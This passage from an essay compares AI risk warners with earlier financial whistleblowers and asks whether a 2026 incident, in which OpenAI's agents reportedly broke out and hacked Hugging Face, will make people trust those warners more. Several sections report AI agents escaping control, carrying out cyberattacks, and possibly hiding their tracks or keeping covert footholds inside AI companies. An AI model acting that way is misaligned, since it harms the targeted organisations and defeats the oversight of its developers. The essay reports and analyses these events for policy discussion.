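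The effect of rising capabilities is even harder to separate from that of the incidents. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that by March, four months before the attack, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. Officials who follow the technology could have become worried then. The agents could break out in July because they were more capable than earlier ones, so rising capabilities partly caused the incidents. Many people also disliked AI for reasons unrelated to losing control of it. In the Veleonis survey, 34 percent mentioned job losses when describing how AI could help or harm them.

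Nobody appears to have run a monthly survey, beginning before July, that asked people whether they believed Hinton, Soares or Amodei about AI. Such a survey would have settled much of this.

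## Reasons the financial cases may or may not carry over to AI

Without a survey of how much people trust the AI risk warners, predictions of how they will fare have to rely on earlier cases, such as Born's and Markopolos's. Nine years before the break-ins, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former staff of the White House's National Security Council, covered the financial and AI warnings in the same book to work out which warnings deserve belief. AI safety writers have argued about the related question of whether a frightening incident makes people act.

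### Clarke and Eddy's test

In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy studied people who foresaw a disaster but could not get others to prevent it. Their cases include Madoff's fraud, the 2008 recession, Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They looked for features these cases shared, then for the same features in people warning of future dangers, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI.

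The result is the *Cassandra coefficient*, a score for how likely a warner is to be right but ignored. It has 24 factors, according to Garber's (2017) review of the book. Clarke grouped the factors under four headings in a video for Big Think. The table applies them to two of the people in the book.

| Heading | What to ask | Markopolos on Madoff | Yudkowsky on AI in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | Is the danger unprecedented, complex or costly to prevent? | Ponzi schemes were familiar, and checking would have cost little | Unprecedented, abstract and very costly to prevent |
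| The decision makers | Is somebody in charge, and can they follow the argument? | The SEC was in charge, but its staff did not follow the argument | Nobody was clearly in charge |
| The warner | Is this a recognised expert who relies on data and has not predicted other disasters? | Strong data and relevant experience, but little known | Well known on this subject, but self-taught and relying on arguments more than data |
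| The critics | Do they find fault with the data, or just dismiss the warner? | Examiners questioned his motives and expertise | Some answered his arguments, and others dismissed them as science fiction |

Clarke gives the most weight to the warner, whom he expects to be an internationally recognised expert, but Markopolos was not one. Clarke also blames the SEC's failure on lawyers who could not understand the mathematics, but the lawyers could have caught Madoff by asking a third party about his trades. An investor who reviewed Clarke's book used its method to score the Madoff case and found that Markopolos's reports would have been given fairly low priority, even though no other financial warner had such strong evidence.

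The score mixes up whether a warning is true with whether people will ignore it. Someone who predicts an alien invasion is also warning of an unprecedented event that no official is responsible for, and critics will dismiss him without looking at his data. These features are evidence that a warning is true only if they are more common among true warnings than false ones. Clarke and Eddy cannot show this because they, like Bezemer, mostly studied people who had been right.

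Some of the factors are more useful. Clarke says that true Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before. That is good evidence for the same reason that having raised no alarm in calm years is. Data also help if outsiders can check them.

Garber objected on more practical grounds that the method depends on an analyst's subjective judgement and does not help officials choose between a new danger and a familiar one, such as a hostile state. Clarke and Eddy also proposed a National Warning Office in the White House to watch for coming disasters. Such an office might have listened to the hedge fund manager who complained about Madoff in 2003, but it would still have had to decide which warnings to believe.

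### The argument over warning shots

Many people worried about AI have hoped that a small disaster would persuade everyone else. Elmore argues against this idea in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, but first describes its appeal. A shocking event can break through denial, show people that others are worried too, and move AI up their list of concerns.

*Preparing for a Warning Shot* gives a reason to expect such events. AI has turned out to be good at some things and bad at others, so it may misbehave in public, as it did in the summer of 2026, before it is capable of causing a catastrophe. Early writers often assumed that AI would go very quickly from seeming safe to causing one.

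The best-known contrary argument comes from Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. In early 2021 he had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to press governments for better protection against pandemics. He saw it as practice for AI. His test case was *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He reasoned as follows:

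1. COVID-19 had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so governments had every reason to prevent another pandemic.
2. Banning gain-of-function research should have been easy, because few scientists wanted to do it and no large industry depended on it.
3. Governments did not ban it.
4. Stopping dangerous AI would be much harder, because companies expect to make enormous profits from it and the danger is more abstract. So a warning shot would probably not be enough.

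Some replies cited cases where governments had acted forcefully, such as the response to the September 11 attacks and the repair of the Y2K computer bug. A person who had worked on British policy during the pandemic said influencing it had felt easy. Another thought Soares was impatient, since campaigners for major laws often expect to spend six to ten years on them.

COVID-19 is also a weaker precedent than Soares suggested. Scientists never settled whether the virus came from a laboratory, so governments failed to act on a suspected cause rather than a proven one. By contrast, OpenAI confirmed within five days of Hugging Face's report that its agents had attacked the company. The pandemic also did eventually have some effect. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that by August 2025 the US government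 seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research.

The supplement adds a second objection, that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any warning shot would therefore come from a weaker system, and AI companies could draw a different lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, the companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

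Something like this happened in July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open AI tools for cyber defence. While responding to an attack, Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models and had turned to Chinese ones. The alliance concluded from the attack that defenders needed more access to AI.

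Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks a warning shot works only on people who already know that such an event would be a sign of danger, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals blame power cuts or faulty software at first, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

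*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that supports an immediate halt to more powerful AI, has a longer list of conditions. The event must come early enough to act on, happen suddenly, shock and surprise people, and be traceable to AI. It must also turn people against further AI development, and a policy with well-placed advocates must already be ready. The post concludes that an event that meets all these conditions may never happen.

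The attack on Hugging Face was clearly traceable to AI, but it was less sudden than it first appeared. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. The public learned of the incidents in stages between July and September, which kept the story in the news but gave people time to get used to it.

### What both sides have said since July

In July, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that politicians might be "unusually amenable to change", though he admitted it was too soon to credit the attack for this. He pointed to two bipartisan bills. In one, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted AI developers to report serious incidents, undergo audits and publish safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe. In the other, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted companies to be able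 to shut down their systems quickly.

Soares sounded more hopeful than he had in 2022. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, he said the attack might be a "big moment" for the world and called it "GPT's first felony". His earlier advice against waiting for a disaster did not rule out responding to one that had happened.

Others were more worried that the chance would pass. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that there might not be another clear warning, because later agents could hide their tracks better and AI companies could cover up what their agents had done. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3 about "red flags" that had appeared inside the company before the attack. Those earlier signs had evidently not alarmed the people who saw them.

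*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, lists the official responses up to mid-September. Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to build the tools to slow down automated AI development. A prediction market linked in a 2022 reply to Soares had given a 7 percent chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate now looks too low, but some signers of the July letter, including Amodei, had been worried for years.

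All this is more than one would expect from Soares's argument about COVID-19, but politicians risk little by asking questions or announcing a bill. A binding law would be a better test, and Congress had not passed one by late September.

### Why a ready remedy counts for more than being right

Political scientists studied warning shots, which they called *focusing events*, long before AI safety writers did. Thomas Birkland defined these as sudden, rare events that cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn of at roughly the same time.

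John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), explained why such events only sometimes lead to new laws. He argued that a major change usually needs a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. These develop separately, so specialists may spend years on a proposal that nobody wants until a disaster or an election opens what Kingdon called a *policy window*. Windows soon close, so people he called *policy entrepreneurs* have to connect the proposal to the problem quickly.

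In this account, it makes no difference who predicted the problem. Born's case fits this. When Long-Term Capital Management failed in 1998, officials could see a problem, but the politics were against her. By 2009 the politics had changed and the Treasury and the G20 had proposals ready, so Congress could adopt rules like hers without her. Markopolos had more influence because he gave Congress a detailed plan when there was an opportunity for reform.

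Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) adds that a disaster's effect on policy depends much on who has organised beforehand. Engineers and earthquake scientists used each new earthquake to press for safer buildings and more research. Few groups did the same after hurricanes, so Congress mostly debated relief for the victims. Groups that stand to lose from an event also organise, and try to limit attention to the issue. Disasters can still break a deadlock. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the following year.

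AI companies were well organised when their opportunity came in July 2026. In August, according to 80,000 Hours, more than 100 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but the call committed them to nothing specific. The White House accord in September was also voluntary. Campaigners for a halt had a proposal ready too, but they had fewer allies who could adopt it.

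If Anyone Builds It offers the invasion of Iraq as a hopeful precedent. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the September 11 attacks gave them an opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. The example supports Kingdon, but it also shows that a policy prepared in advance can be adopted after a crisis even if it doesn't address the cause.

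### The harm was small

Millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the 2008 crisis. The attack on Hugging Face kept the company's security team busy but did no major damage to its systems or customers, according to 80,000 Hours. The limited damage makes AI risk warners less likely to gain standing. Few voters have lost anything to be angry about, and opponents can say the damage was contained, as the financial warners' opponents did after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management.

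*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two earlier cyberattacks that did not depend on AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, was less sophisticated and did no physical damage, but the company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The July attack was more like the Ukrainian one, because it was technically remarkable but hardly affected daily life.

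Even a much deadlier event might not persuade sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that a series of incidents ending in 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 percent to 0.25 percent. The post takes this as a sign of inertia, but it also mentions that their estimates may have stayed low because they expected a strong public reaction to make a later catastrophe less likely.

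The AI warners have one advantage over Born because the cause is clearer in their case. Economists still disagree about how much derivatives contributed to the crisis, but nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The final proof might come too late

Born was proved right ten years after her warning, but someone who warns that AI will kill everyone cannot be vindicated in the same way, because no one would be alive to recognize it.

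Someone who warns of extinction is at a disadvantage in any public comparison with a sceptic, because survival itself can only count against the warning. Suppose the warner puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 50 percent and the sceptic puts it at 1 percent. Ten safe years would favour the sceptic's estimate by about two to one (0.99 ÷ 0.5). Extinction would favour the warner's by fifty to one, but nobody would be alive to make the comparison.

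Clarke described a milder version of this problem to Big Think. When the climate scientist James Hansen predicted a rapid rise in sea level, critics complained that he was not following the scientific method. Hansen replied that he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly to satisfy them.

AI risk warners therefore depend on smaller predictions that people can check in time. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its own scale of loss of control. A scale like this is most useful when its authors publish it before the events, because nobody can then accuse them of redefining the danger afterwards. Cotra predicted in late August that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden foothold inside an AI company. Researchers could test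 for this capability in a controlled experiment, though a real foothold might go unnoticed.

The danger from AI also lies mostly in the future, which should help the people warning about it. By the time Roubini became famous, it was too late to prevent the crisis he had forecast. Governments that come to fear AI will still have decisions to make, and they may want advice from people who have thought about it for years.

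### The warners want different things

Sanders and Casar's ban, Obernolte and Trahan's audits, and Lieu and Moran's shutdown rule would treat the AI industry very differently. The financial warners disagreed too, but mostly about separate problems. Congress could regulate swaps and pay whistleblowers in the same law without deciding whether White was right about interest rates. The AI proposals compete much more directly, because anyone who thinks audits are enough has no reason to support a ban.

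Disagreement among experts makes those who want the strongest measures less likely to gain standing, because a legislator can vote for the mildest bill and tell voters that he has dealt with the problem. Clarke and Eddy warned against such responses, in which officials order another study or take a step too small for the danger. Garber says they call this *satisficing*. Disagreement also gives officials a reason to wait until the experts settle it.

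But it may help the moderates. A proposal for outside auditors looks more reasonable next to a proposal for a ban, and supporters of auditing can offer politicians something to pass.

### Some of the warners run the companies

Amodei and Altman are in roughly the position of someone who runs a bank like Lehman Brothers while saying that such banks could ruin the economy. None of the financial warners was in that position. They know their companies from the inside, as Moore did, but they can also act on their own warnings. On August 26, for example, OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to 80,000 Hours.

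Governments are more likely to consult AI risk warners who help run AI companies, but the public is less likely to trust them. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". He is well placed to judge, but his company went on building more powerful models. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced systems to the public less than two months after the attack became known.

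Warnings from company heads may also make it harder for independent warners to gain trust. People who suspect Altman of warning about AI to advertise his product may suspect Soares of the same motive, though Soares has only a book to sell.

### Some of the warners already had high rank

Hinton and Bengio had won the highest honours in their field before July. In the financial cases, earlier rank best predicted who got an official post, so governments are more likely to consult these two than Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo.

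But a Nobel laureate has little standing left to gain, and if a government appointed Hinton or Bengio to a post, it would be hard to tell whether the incidents had contributed. Rajan's career raises the same difficulty. A rise in standing would be easier to see in someone like Soares. According to *Against Moloch 38*, he published an opinion article on the attack in the *New York Times*, months after complaining that journalists were ignoring the subject.

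Early prominence can also make it harder for officials to change course later. Governments had listened to Hinton and Bengio for three years before the attack and had not slowed AI down, so officials who changed course now would have to explain why they had not done so when two of the field's most honoured scientists first asked. Born's opponents were in a similar position in October 1998, and they did not change their minds.
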